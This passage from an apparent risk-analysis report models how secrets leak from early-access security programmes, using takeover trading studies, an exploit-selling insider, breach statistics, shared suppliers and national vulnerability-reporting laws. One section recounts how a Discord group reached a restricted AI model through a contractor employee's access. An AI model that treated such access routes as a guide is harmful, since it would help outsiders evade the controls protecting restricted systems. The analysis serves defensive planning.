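The ceiling affected Grimes's own results. In 2016, he found that a conspiracy of 411,000 people would take 3.68 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure and that one of 714,000 would take 3.17 years. With Np, the times are about 1.8 years and one year. In his 2021 paper on COVID-19, he expressed nearly the same p as a weekly rate, which raised the ceiling to one expected leak a week. He found that about 887,000 drug company staff would reach 95% in 45 weeks, compared with 3.15 years for a group of about 736,000 in the 2016 paper. The 2021 group is only a fifth larger, so most of the difference comes from using weeks instead of years.

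For a pool of 1,000 people, the ceiling makes little difference, far less than the uncertainty about p. It matters for a pool of 5,000, such as 200 organisations with 25 seats each.

### Evidence from company takeovers

A better test of whether risk rises with the number of insiders would use many secrets of the same kind, shared with groups of different sizes. Company takeovers come close to meeting these conditions. Before a buyer announces a bid, the banks and investors financing it know that the target's share price will probably jump. If one of them leaks this or trades on it, unusual trading may appear before the announcement.

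In *More insiders, more insider trading*, Acharya and Johnson (2010) studied private-equity buyouts from 2000 to 2006 and compared the amount of suspicious trading before each bid with the number of parties financing it. Deals with more equity investors had more suspicious trading in shares and options, while deals with more lenders had more in bonds and credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults.

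The result is more convincing because extra lenders go with suspicious trading in debt, and extra shareholders with suspicious trading in shares. Deal size wouldn't easily explain this pattern. Larger deals attract more financiers and more speculation, so one would expect some connection between the two even without leaks, but not necessarily a match between the type of insider and the type of trading.

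The study supports the direction of the effect in the headcount model, but it can't be used to estimate p for software flaws. It counts financing parties, each with an unknown number of staff, and it measures suspicious trades, which are only a proxy for leaks. Takeover news is also easier to profit from, since anyone with a brokerage account can trade on it, whereas someone who learns of a software flaw has to find a buyer or know how to exploit it.

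Acharya and Johnson also argue that more insiders need not mean more insider trading. In their theoretical model, the best policy is to make detection and punishment stricter as the number of insiders grows, and this can reduce insider trading overall. In terms of the leak formula, p would fall as N rises. An early-access programme could aim for the same effect by logging more and checking more closely as it expands. If its security team stays the same size while the programme adds people, p would probably rise.

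### An insider who sold exploits

Peter Williams, general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The components were meant only for the US government and selected allies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Trenchant was an exploit business, not an early-access recipient, but its staff held much the same kind of secret and had to protect it in much the same way.

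Williams had the sort of background that vetting is supposed to favour. Uren (2025) writes in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. He was also the general manager. Someone in that role can presumably reach more material than a junior analyst and faces fewer questions about why he wants it, yet each would count as one person in N.

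The case also shows that the estimated risk depends on whether we count leaks or leakers. Eight components were stolen in three years, or 2.7 a year. If different employees had leaked them independently, the chance of at least one more leak in the following year would be 93%. If we count one leaker in three years, the chance is 28%. The second count makes more sense, because removing one man would have stopped all eight thefts. Someone who sells a secret and gets away with it is far more likely to sell another than a random colleague is to sell one, so leaks within an organisation come in clusters.

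Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that Williams also agreed to give the buyer paid support after the sale. He admitted that his actions cost the company $35 million. CyberScoop puts his price at millions of dollars, and the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million along with cryptocurrency and property, including a house. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The prospect of prison had not deterred him from continuing for three years.

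We can't estimate from one case how common such people are without knowing how many others had similar access and didn't sell, and how many sold and were never caught. But the case does rule out the idea that a small, carefully vetted group of professionals has a p of practically zero.

### Onward sharing

Organisers count the people they approve, but those people often have to tell others. A security engineer who receives a finding may need a developer to write the fix and a contractor to install it, and the contractor may need to ask a colleague. Staff turnover also adds people. If a company has 20 seats and replaces a fifth of the holders each year, 24 people will have had access to the findings by the end of the first year, though never more than 20 at once.

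Suppose everyone who learns of a finding tells r new people on average, and these people do the same. A pool that starts with N people has N + Nr after one round of sharing and N + Nr + Nr² after two. If r is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches

N / (1 − r).

If r is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the total keeps growing. At exactly 1, every round adds another N people. For a pool that starts with 50 people:

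| r | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 136 | 234 | 500 |
| 1 | 150 | 300 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 238 | 1,039 | No limit |

The total is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. With r at 0.9, halving the initial list from 50 people to 25 cuts the eventual total from 500 to 250, but keeping all 50 and reducing r to 0.5 cuts it to 100. Need-to-know rules like those of the linux-distros list are one way to lower r. Seat limits on a hosted tool do less to lower it, because they restrict who can log in but don't stop a user from passing on what the tool found.

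As people run out of colleagues who need to know, they start telling people who have already heard, so r falls. The end of the embargo also limits the pool's growth. If each round takes a week, a 14-day embargo has time for only two rounds, and a pool with r at 1.5 grows less than fivefold. Over 13 weeks, the same pool of 50 people would grow to about 29,000 if r stayed at 1.5. A short embargo therefore limits the number of people who know, which the basic formula leaves out, as well as the time each of them has to leak.

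If r is 0.5, the 1,000 cleared people from the earlier example become 2,000. With the highest value of p and the hazard Np, the chance of a leak over a year rises from 22% to 39%, assuming everyone hears near the start. Organisers who look only at the list of approved users would miss half the people who could leak.

As long as recipients have permission to share, each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Once the material has leaked, r describes how it spreads among outsiders, who have different reasons for sharing. A criminal group with a working exploit may want to keep it secret, because wide use makes it more likely that someone will notice the attacks and fix the flaw. A broker, by contrast, makes money by selling exploits on. Operation Zero, the broker that bought from Williams, claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. The US Treasury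 has since sanctioned it.

The average r doesn't show how much people differ in how many others they tell. Suppose nine in ten people who get hold of a leaked finding tell nobody, and the tenth tells 15 others. Then r is 1.5, so the number of people who know grows on average. Yet if the finding first reaches just one outsider, there is about a 94% chance that the spread stops, usually at that person. If it reaches 50 people at once, the chance that it stops is only about 4%, because there are probably a few sharers among them. Most leaks to one outsider could therefore be harmless while a few spread very widely, and an organiser who had seen several small leaks stop might wrongly conclude that r was below 1.

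### The Mythos access case of April 2026

Access to a tool can spread in the same way, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the forum as a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used this person's access and an informed guess about where to find the model, based partly on information from an earlier breach at another company.

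The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, and had given the journalists screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. By 28 April, Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other concerns of this kind, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre. So the outsiders had the model for between two and three weeks. The bulletin says there were three of them, based on press reports.

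Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so some important claims come only from the group or people close to it. These include the claim that the group never used Mythos for hacking, reportedly to avoid detection, and a claim by Bloomberg's source that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to Mythos, but it doesn't establish what they had done with it over the previous two weeks. Anthropic's wording suggests that it may have learned of the access from journalists. If so, a more discreet group could have kept its access for longer.

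Lindner went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, and this case does little to support it. The group got in because one of its members happened to work for the right contractor, and a foreign intelligence service would have had to find its own way in. However, a service that did get in would not have revealed its access to Bloomberg, as the group did.

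Lindner also said that adding members to the group made a leak more likely. That is true in general, but it doesn't explain this leak, because the contractor was working for Anthropic and apparently wasn't one of the 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing. If Anthropic had admitted only ten organisations, the contractor's employee would presumably have had the same access. A count of the people with access should therefore include the developer's own staff and contractors, who will be the majority when the programme is small.

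A leak on the first day would be unlikely if the leak rate were constant. At 1% per organisation per year, 50 organisations have about a 1 in 730 chance of a leak on any given day. For 1,000 people, the chance is about 1 in 1,500 at Grimes's highest value of p and about 1 in 90,000 at his lowest. The timing could still be bad luck, and people notice cases like this because they are striking. But launch day was probably riskier than an ordinary day. Access arrangements were new, and the public had just learned that the model existed and that they couldn't have it. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was in effect a challenge to outsiders to get in. For curious people like those in the Discord group, the appeal of getting in would have been strongest at the start, before others had managed it and before comparable models became available.

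## Differences in security maturity and shared points of failure

Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor, so keeping them out depended heavily on one company's security maturity. Because maturity varies, two recipients of the same size can have very different leak rates.

In the formula λ = s + np, s covers break-ins and np covers the n people with access. Access control lowers n by limiting who can open a finding, and lowers s by making it harder for anyone else to log in as one of them. Monitoring lowers p, because people are less likely to copy things if they expect someone to notice. Experience with embargoes mostly lowers q, the one-off chance of a slip such as publishing an advisory on the wrong day.

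Responding quickly to an intrusion limits the damage, though it doesn't prevent the first leak. Suppose a recipient takes in 10 findings a week and has 20 open at any time. An intruder who is removed after a week has seen about 30 findings, while one who stays for a year, as Mozilla's did, has seen about 540. A prompt warning also lets the organiser release the patch earlier.

Security practices vary considerably among ordinary companies. The UK science and technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) found that 47% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 30% monitored users. About three-quarters of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses, which have fewer than 10 staff.

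AI chatbots have added a new way to leak information by accident. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that source code was the type of data employees most often submitted to outside AI models against company policy. An engineer who pastes an embargoed finding into a personal chatbot account has shared it outside the early-access group, even if no attacker ever sees it.

### One weak recipient against fifty strong ones

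Because leak rates add, one recipient with a rate of 5% a year contributes as much risk as fifty with rates of 0.1% each. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 9.5% with all 51 recipients and 4.9% without the weak one. Removing the other fifty instead would also lower the chance to 4.9%, but it would harm defenders far more.

A small pool can be riskier than a large one. Ten recipients who each have a 2% annual chance of leaking have an 18% chance of at least one leak in a year, while a hundred recipients at 0.1% each have a 9.5% chance.

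### Are later recipients riskier?

Organisers usually start with organisations they know and trust, so a growing pool tends to take in weaker ones. Some participants may leak through inexperience, but CERT/CC warns that others, without any malice, reveal a flaw earlier than the coordinator would like because of their own priorities.

If the first 50 recipients each leak at a rate of 0.2% a year and the next 150 at 1%, the pool becomes four times as large but the expected number of leaks rises sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 a year. Good screening could keep the newcomers' rate at 0.2%, and the expected number would then rise only fourfold.

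Anthropic does screen. The June announcement didn't list the security requirements for joining Glasswing, but the rules for the October scheme are public. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to these controls:

| Tier | Controls |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication; the same limit on keys; company-domain accounts; organisation-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks |
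| Specialized Access | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, so a stolen key works much like a stolen password. Phishing-resistant authentication uses something like a hardware key, which a fake login page can't capture. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access too will require phishing-resistant authentication and will ban long-lived API keys.

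Even the lowest tier requires something that more than half of UK businesses lack, so these rules should keep out some weak applicants or make them improve. But an attestation is only the applicant's word. Anthropic can enforce some rules through its own software, which in the upper two tiers cuts off an organisation's access if it exceeds its seat limit, but the software can't show whether anyone carried out the background checks. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access must also supply evidence of a security programme, such as a current certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard.

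The controls mainly protect logins and devices, and few of them show whether an applicant can keep an embargo. The closest evidence is full membership of FIRST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Security firms seeking Red Team Access can qualify with either of these, but they can use a testing accreditation instead.

Older members don't necessarily face stricter checks than newer ones. Anthropic says Glasswing members move to the top tier without reapproval for current models and keep their existing access on the same terms. Newcomers to Defense Access meet lighter requirements but get a model with more safeguards in place. A login stolen from one of them is therefore less useful to an attacker, even though every tier includes the same Mythos model.

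The requirements probably limit how much the average leak rate rises as the pool grows. Anthropic has published no leak counts by tier or joining date, so we can't check whether later recipients are riskier.

### Breach rates by size, sector and security rating

No public dataset gives leak rates for early-access recipients. The closest substitute is data on how often organisations suffer security breaches, which may at least show which recipients are riskier.

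Larger businesses report more trouble. DSIT asked UK businesses about the previous 12 months:

| Business size | Any breach or attack | Cyber crime |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 69% | 48% |

The survey counts only the attacks that businesses noticed and were willing to report. Large companies have more staff and systems to attack, but they probably also notice a larger share of attacks, which may explain some of the difference.

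Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on more than 150,000 publicly known incidents, estimates that a typical firm has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident in the next year, up from 2.5% in 2008. Firms with under $10 million in annual revenue have 0.60 times the median organisation's chance, while those with over $100 billion have 3.46 times, a roughly sixfold difference.

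The 9.3% is deliberately high. Cyentia, a research firm, doesn't know how many organisations exist worldwide, so it divides by the number in its incident database, which leaves out every firm that has never had a publicly known incident. The choice of denominator greatly affects the result. When the same study divides incidents by the number of firms of each size, the largest corporations have roughly 1,200 times as many incidents per firm as the smallest. That comparison also counts repeat incidents, and security breaches at small shops rarely become public.

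Size is a poor guide to how likely a company is to leak a particular finding. Taken at face value, these figures would make Glasswing's first partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, riskier than most of the organisations that came later, the opposite of what CERT/CC's warning would lead us to expect. But an incident anywhere in a huge company counts against it, even if the company keeps its findings in one well-guarded system.

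The differences between sectors are smaller and less stable. Cyentia's latest estimates of the annual chance of an incident are 11.2% for manufacturing, 10.9% for the public sector, 9.1% for healthcare, 8.4% for information companies, 6.8% for finance and 4.5% for utilities. But an appendix to the same study puts finance at 1.44 times the median sector and manufacturing at 1.03 times, probably because the two rankings cover different periods. Utilities are near the bottom of both, so the power and water companies that joined Glasswing in June don't look especially risky by this measure.

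Security ratings are more promising because they are meant to measure security itself. Rating firms score companies on signs visible from outside, such as badly configured servers. Bitsight, which sells such ratings, cites an analysis by the insurance data firm Verisk in which companies rated 700 or more had a breach probability below 1%, compared with nearly 3% for those rated below 500. In an older Bitsight study of 27,458 companies over two years, those rated 400 or lower were about five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as highly rated ones.

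Bitsight has an obvious interest in these results, but a study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan offers some reassurance. Marsh McLennan chose its own method and also found that the ratings correlated with incidents, according to Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022).

The studies disagree much more about how common breaches are. Bitsight's older study used 2,671 breaches, or about 4.9 per 100 companies per year if all happened at the companies it rated. That rate is higher than even Verisk's figure for poorly rated firms, but about half Cyentia's figure for a typical firm. Much of this disagreement must come from differences in what counts as a breach and which firms are in the sample.

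Ratings are therefore more useful for choosing between applicants than for estimating λ. Suppose half of a 100-member pool leaks at 0.5% a year and the other half at 1.5%. Removing 50 members at random would cut the expected number of leaks by about half, but removing the 50 with the higher rate would cut it by three-quarters. Using ratings to pick those 50 works only if ratings predict leaks of findings as well as they predict breaches, which none of these studies tested.

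### How far a breach rate overstates the leak rate

Most breaches wouldn't expose a protected finding. In DSIT's survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, but many of them had only received fraudulent emails. Only 19% experienced a cyber crime, and only 3% experienced one other than phishing. Using 43% as a leak rate would overstate the risk at least fourteenfold, since even the 3% includes crimes without data theft.

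Verizon defines an incident as any event that harms the security of information, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. An attack that knocks a website offline is usually only an incident. About a third of incidents in finance were breaches (1,300 of 3,809), compared with nearly all in healthcare and about 71% across the whole dataset.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the leak rate. A 9.3% annual chance of an incident corresponds to about 0.098 incidents a year, and if 71% of incidents involve stolen or exposed data, there are about 0.069 breaches a year. If we assume that one breach in ten reaches the system where the recipient keeps its findings, the leak rate is about 0.7% a year, roughly a thirteenth of the annual chance of an incident.

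An embargo usually lasts much less than a year, so the chance for any one finding is even lower. Over three months it is about 0.17%, or 1/54 of the original 9.3%. Over 14 days it is about 0.027%, or 1/350 of the original.

The one-in-ten figure is a guess. It would be much too low for a company that keeps findings in a ticket system open to all its engineers, and probably too high for one that keeps them on a separate network. So the fact that 0.7% is close to the 1% used in the earlier examples isn't evidence for either number.

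Breach statistics also miss some leaks. Cyentia's database won't include an engineer who tells a friend about a flaw, or a spy whom nobody detects. Early-access recipients may attract more determined attackers than a typical firm because they have details of unpublished flaws. So although the breach rate overstates the risk from ordinary intrusions, the total risk of a leak could be higher than that rate.

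### When recipients share a supplier

To include a shared supplier, such as a company that hosts the recipients' ticket systems, we can split each recipient's leak rate λ into two parts. A fraction β comes from a supplier that the whole pool uses, and the rest comes from the recipient's own weaknesses. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. The N separate parts add up to N(1 − β)λ, but the shared part counts only once, because one break-in at the supplier affects everybody. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

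P(T) = 1 − exp(−[N(1 − β) + β]λT).

With 50 recipients at 1% a year each, one year gives:

| Share of risk from the supplier (β) | Chance of at least one leak | Chance of a supplier breach that hits all 50 | Expected number of recipients hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |

The expected number of recipients hit stays the same because each one still has a 1% rate. A higher β means leaks happen less often but affect more recipients at once.

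Whether that is better depends on what the recipients hold. If all 50 hold the same embargoed finding, a single leak ends the secrecy, so concentrating the risk helps. But if each recipient holds 200 findings of its own, roughly the average for the early Glasswing partners, a supplier breach could expose all 10,000. An organiser might reasonably prefer a 39% chance of losing a few hundred findings to a 1% chance of losing them all.

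The table keeps each recipient's total risk at 1%, but a shared supplier usually adds to it. If the 50 recipients keep all their own risk and also start using a supplier with a 1% annual breach rate, the chance of at least one leak rises from 39% to 40%, the same as if one more recipient had been added. The expected number of recipients hit doubles, from 0.5 to 1, because a breach at the supplier hits all 50.

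Shared suppliers also reduce the benefit of a smaller pool. Cutting the number of recipients from 50 to 25 lowers the chance of a leak from 39% to 22% if each recipient's risk is independent, but makes no difference if all the risk comes from one shared supplier. If the 50 recipients are divided equally among five suppliers that carry all the risk, the chance of a leak is 4.9%, the same as for five independent recipients.

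### How much breach risk comes through third parties?

The latest edition of Verizon's data covers October 2024 to November 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. A third party was involved in 48% of them, up from 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before that. The share was 61% in manufacturing, 40% in education, 34% in finance and 32% in healthcare.

Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) says Verizon presents the breach of Drift, a chat product from the sales software company Salesloft, as a textbook case of one supplier exposing many customers. The victims included the security firm Zscaler, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Zscaler's security expertise did not protect it from a weakness at its supplier.

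Verizon's 48% is too broad to use as β. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, third-party breaches include those through the software supply chain, vendors that host a company's data and vendors connected to its network. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that the previous edition's figure also included vulnerabilities in other companies' software. A vendor that only one member of the pool uses adds nothing to β, even if every breach at that member comes through it.

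Software flaws are harder to classify. When attackers started exploiting SharePoint in July 2025, they had to break into each victim separately, but every organisation running a vulnerable server was at risk in the same week. Recipients that use the same product can therefore leak at about the same time without sharing any supplier's systems. For most pools, β is probably well below 0.48, but we would need a list of the suppliers and products that recipients share to say how far below.

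Few recipients could provide a good list of their suppliers. Only 15% of UK businesses, and 48% of large ones, review the risks from their immediate suppliers, according to DSIT. Suppliers can also be slow to fix the problems a review finds. In Verizon's data on third parties' cloud accounts, half of the problems with multi-factor authentication were fixed within a month, but fixing half of the weak passwords and permission errors took almost eight months. A three-month embargo could easily end before a supplier fixes a weak password.

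Hu (2022) offers more direct evidence that suppliers affect risk. A model based on a company's own characteristics predicted future data breaches better when it also included information about the company's supply-chain network. The gain was only 2.3% on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks companies by risk. Information about a recipient's suppliers therefore helps somewhat in assessing its risk, but it can't replace information about the recipient itself.

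Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) looked at the 50 largest incidents involving several organisations and found that the costliest usually spread through trusted access or shared data. The most useful question to ask a recipient is therefore which outside companies can reach the findings. An organiser doesn't need to investigate suppliers that can't, such as a catering firm, even if their security is terrible.

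For hosted models, the developer and its cloud partners are shared points of failure. For instance, the usage data that Anthropic retains puts material from many recipients in one place. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud infrastructure they control. This would lower β in the model because a breach at Anthropic would expose less. However, attackers would have more separate stores to target, and many of these would probably still be hosted by the same few cloud companies.

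Security firms can become shared points of failure too. Anthropic allows approved firms to use the models on their customers' behalf, provided that the firm's own staff run the models and customers receive only finished work. This prevents customers from accessing the models, but an intruder at the firm could find unpatched flaws in all of its customers' systems.

### When the common leak rate is unknown

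If all recipients share a leak rate that is very uncertain, using the average rate can overstate the chance of a leak by a lot, even if they have no supplier in common. Suppose 50 recipients hold material for a year, and there is a 90% chance that their shared leak rate is 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. The average rate is 1%, which would give a 39% chance of at least one leak. But the chance is 4.9% at the low rate and 99% at the high one, and the weighted average is 14%.

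This happens because the chance of at least one leak levels off as the rate rises. The high rate is 91 times the low one, but it can't make a leak 91 times as likely, because no probability exceeds 100%. This is an example of Jensen's inequality.

For a smoother range of possible rates, we can use a gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates. If the mean rate is m and the shape parameter is k, the average chance of a leak is

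1 − (1 + NmT/k)⁻ᵏ.

A small k means great uncertainty about the leak rate. If 50 recipients have access for a year and the mean rate is 1% per recipient per year, the chance of at least one leak is 24% when k is 0.25 and 33% when k is 1. As k grows, the chance approaches 39%, the usual figure for a fixed 1% rate.

This gives an organiser only limited reassurance. In the first example, using the most likely rate instead of the average would be a worse mistake, because it gives 4.9% when the true figure is 14%. The expected number of leaks also stays at 0.5 however uncertain the rate is, so the uncertainty doesn't help with a hosted tool if every stolen login does further damage.

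After a year without leaks, this organiser could lower the probability that the recipients have the high rate from 10% to about 0.1%, because at least one of 50 recipients at 9.1% would almost certainly have leaked by then. The organiser would learn much less about a shared supplier with a 1% annual breach rate, since even at ten times that rate, about nine years in ten would pass without a breach.

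## Recipients in several jurisdictions

A government can be a shared point of failure for every recipient under its authority. If ten companies in one country have to report flaws to the same ministry, a finding sent to any of them may end up there, however well the companies guard their own systems. Officials can also pressure a firm without citing a particular law. A developer often has no practical way to punish a foreign firm that breaks a confidentiality agreement. Export rules can also end a recipient's access suddenly.

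### China's two-day rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect that September. Article 7 requires companies that provide hardware or software to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of learning about them. The deadline applies whether or not a patch exists.

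Experts disagree about who has to meet China's two-day deadline for reporting flaws. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, list the deadline only for the company that provides the flawed product. Network operators have to check and repair their systems, and the rule only encourages everyone else to report. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, think the deadline also covers flaws in products that a company uses. They cite the Log4j case, in which Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a flaw in software that Alibaba hadn't written.

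The wording of Article 7 favours the narrower reading. The Alibaba case suggests that the ministry expects more than the text requires, at least from its partners, but the ministry suspended a partnership rather than imposing one of the fines in the Provisions.

On the narrow reading, a Chinese antivirus company that gets advance notice of a Windows flaw doesn't have to report it to the ministry, because the company didn't make Windows, but on the broad reading it must do so within two days. Cary and Del Rosso also say the duty applies to foreign companies doing business in China, and they found a handful of foreign manufacturers on a list of firms that submit flaws in their own industrial control products. If so, Microsoft might have to report Windows flaws itself, regardless of who belongs to its partner programme.

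The length of the embargo matters too. A company that hears about a flaw six or 24 hours before the patch can wait until the patch is public and still report on time, but one that hears 14 days ahead would have to report 12 days before the patch.

MIIT must pass the reports on to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC shares details of flaws with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these include both a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which is China's foreign intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hack of the US insurer Anthem. A company's report can therefore reach people whose job is to break into foreign systems.

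The MSS also gets flaws through its own database. In 2023, 151 companies belonged to its support scheme, and Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that they had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. According to The Wire China, 12 of the 19 Chinese companies in Microsoft's programme belonged to this scheme in 2025, ten of them in its top tier. The Wire China gives the top tier's quota as 20 flaws a year, while Cary and Del Rosso give 35. Either way, a company short of its quota has a reason to pass on what Microsoft sends it, although it isn't clear whether a flaw that Microsoft already knows about would count. So even if the narrow reading of the 2021 rule is correct, a finding could still reach the state through this scheme.

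The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) asserts that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. The public evidence for this is mostly indirect. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that the MSS database was slow to publish serious flaws, probably because the ministry's hackers were using them. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days (flaws that have no patch yet) and called this a likely result of the new rule. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

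The researchers' own evidence comes from CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If MIIT had been telling manufacturers about flaws in their products, the manufacturers would have released patches and the database would have published the details. One foreign manufacturer told the researchers that it was submitting flaws in its own products and getting nothing back. This is good evidence that MIIT receives reports without passing them on to manufacturers, but the cause could be disorganisation rather than secrecy.

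The rule also helps defenders, because vendors have to fix flaws promptly and tell their users, and researchers may not publish details before the vendor has acted. Cary and Del Rosso also think that Chinese security companies could use the ministry's reports to detect attacks before a patch exists, though they couldn't confirm that these companies have access to them. Microsoft shares flaws with security companies for the same reason.

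The rule makes sharing one-sided in an international pool because it forbids disclosing unpublished flaws to anyone overseas except the product's maker. A Chinese recipient that discovers something important about an embargoed flaw may tell the maker, but not a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC or the other recipients abroad.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was more worried about other countries copying the rule. She told The Record, in *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, that a government's collection of unpatched flaws is a valuable target for theft by its adversaries.

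### The EU's narrower duty

The European Union also has a reporting duty. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They file through a single platform, which sends each report to one national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That team normally forwards the report to its counterparts in other member states where the product is on sale.

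| | China's Provisions | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The product's provider, and possibly others | The product's manufacturer |
| Which flaws | Any flaw in the product | Only flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details |
| Who gets the report first | MIIT | One national response team and ENISA |
| Who gets it next | Ministry of Public Security and CNCERT/CC | Response teams in other affected member states |
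| Maximum company fine | 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The most important difference is that China requires companies to report flaws even if attackers are not yet using them, while the EU does not. A company that used an AI model to find 200 unknown flaws in its own products would have to report all 200 in China, but only those already being used by attackers in the EU. The EU duty also applies only to the manufacturer, so a European antivirus company that gets early notice of a Windows flaw does not have to report it.

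The Act also lets the first response team delay forwarding a report on security grounds, for as long as strictly necessary. In exceptional cases, even ENISA gets only general information until the team releases the rest.

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts criticized the 24-hour deadline in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would get a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal and the agencies could misuse. They wanted reporting to start only after a fix was available. Supporters of the reporting duty argue that response teams can't warn anyone about attacks they don't know about.

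The critics' concern is reasonable, but much of it is addressed by limiting reports to exploited flaws, which at least one attacker already knows about. Suppose ENISA and the response teams of all 27 member states get a report, and each body has the 1% annual leak rate used in earlier examples. Together they add about a 1% chance of a leak over 14 days, and a leak would mainly help attackers who don't yet know about the flaw. A break-in at the central platform would be more serious because it could expose many flaws at once.

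### Why the tenth recipient may add less than the first

Suppose each company in a country has a chance r of reporting a finding to its government, and a government that holds the finding passes it to attackers, including its own hackers, at a rate of γ a year. Only the first report matters, because the government can't learn the same thing twice. If companies decide independently and any report comes early in the year, the k-th company in the country adds

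λ + r(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹γ

expected leaks a year. The first term is the company's own leak rate. The second is the chance that this company reports and none of the previous ones did, multiplied by the government's rate. The table uses 1% for λ and 20% for γ, both chosen only for illustration.

| Chance that a company reports (r) | Added by the 1st company | Added by the 10th | Ten companies in one country | One company in each of ten countries |
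|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

If companies usually report to their government, the first recipient in a country brings almost all the risk from that government, and the tenth adds little beyond the risk that it leaks the material itself. Adding that tenth recipient could carry about a tenth or less of the risk of adding the first recipient in another country with a similar law. If companies rarely report, a recipient adds about the same risk wherever it is.

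The formula also shows why expelling one company may barely reduce the risk of a leak. If a country has 19 recipients and each has a 50% chance of reporting the finding to the government, the government is practically certain to learn of it, even after one recipient is removed. If each has only a 5% chance, removing one lowers the government's chance of learning from 62% to 60%. To lower it substantially, the organiser has to change what all the recipients in that country get.

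### Microsoft's partner programme, 2008 to 2021

Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), its early-notice scheme for security companies, in 2008. Partners sign a confidentiality agreement, and their contract bars them from taking part in offensive attacks.

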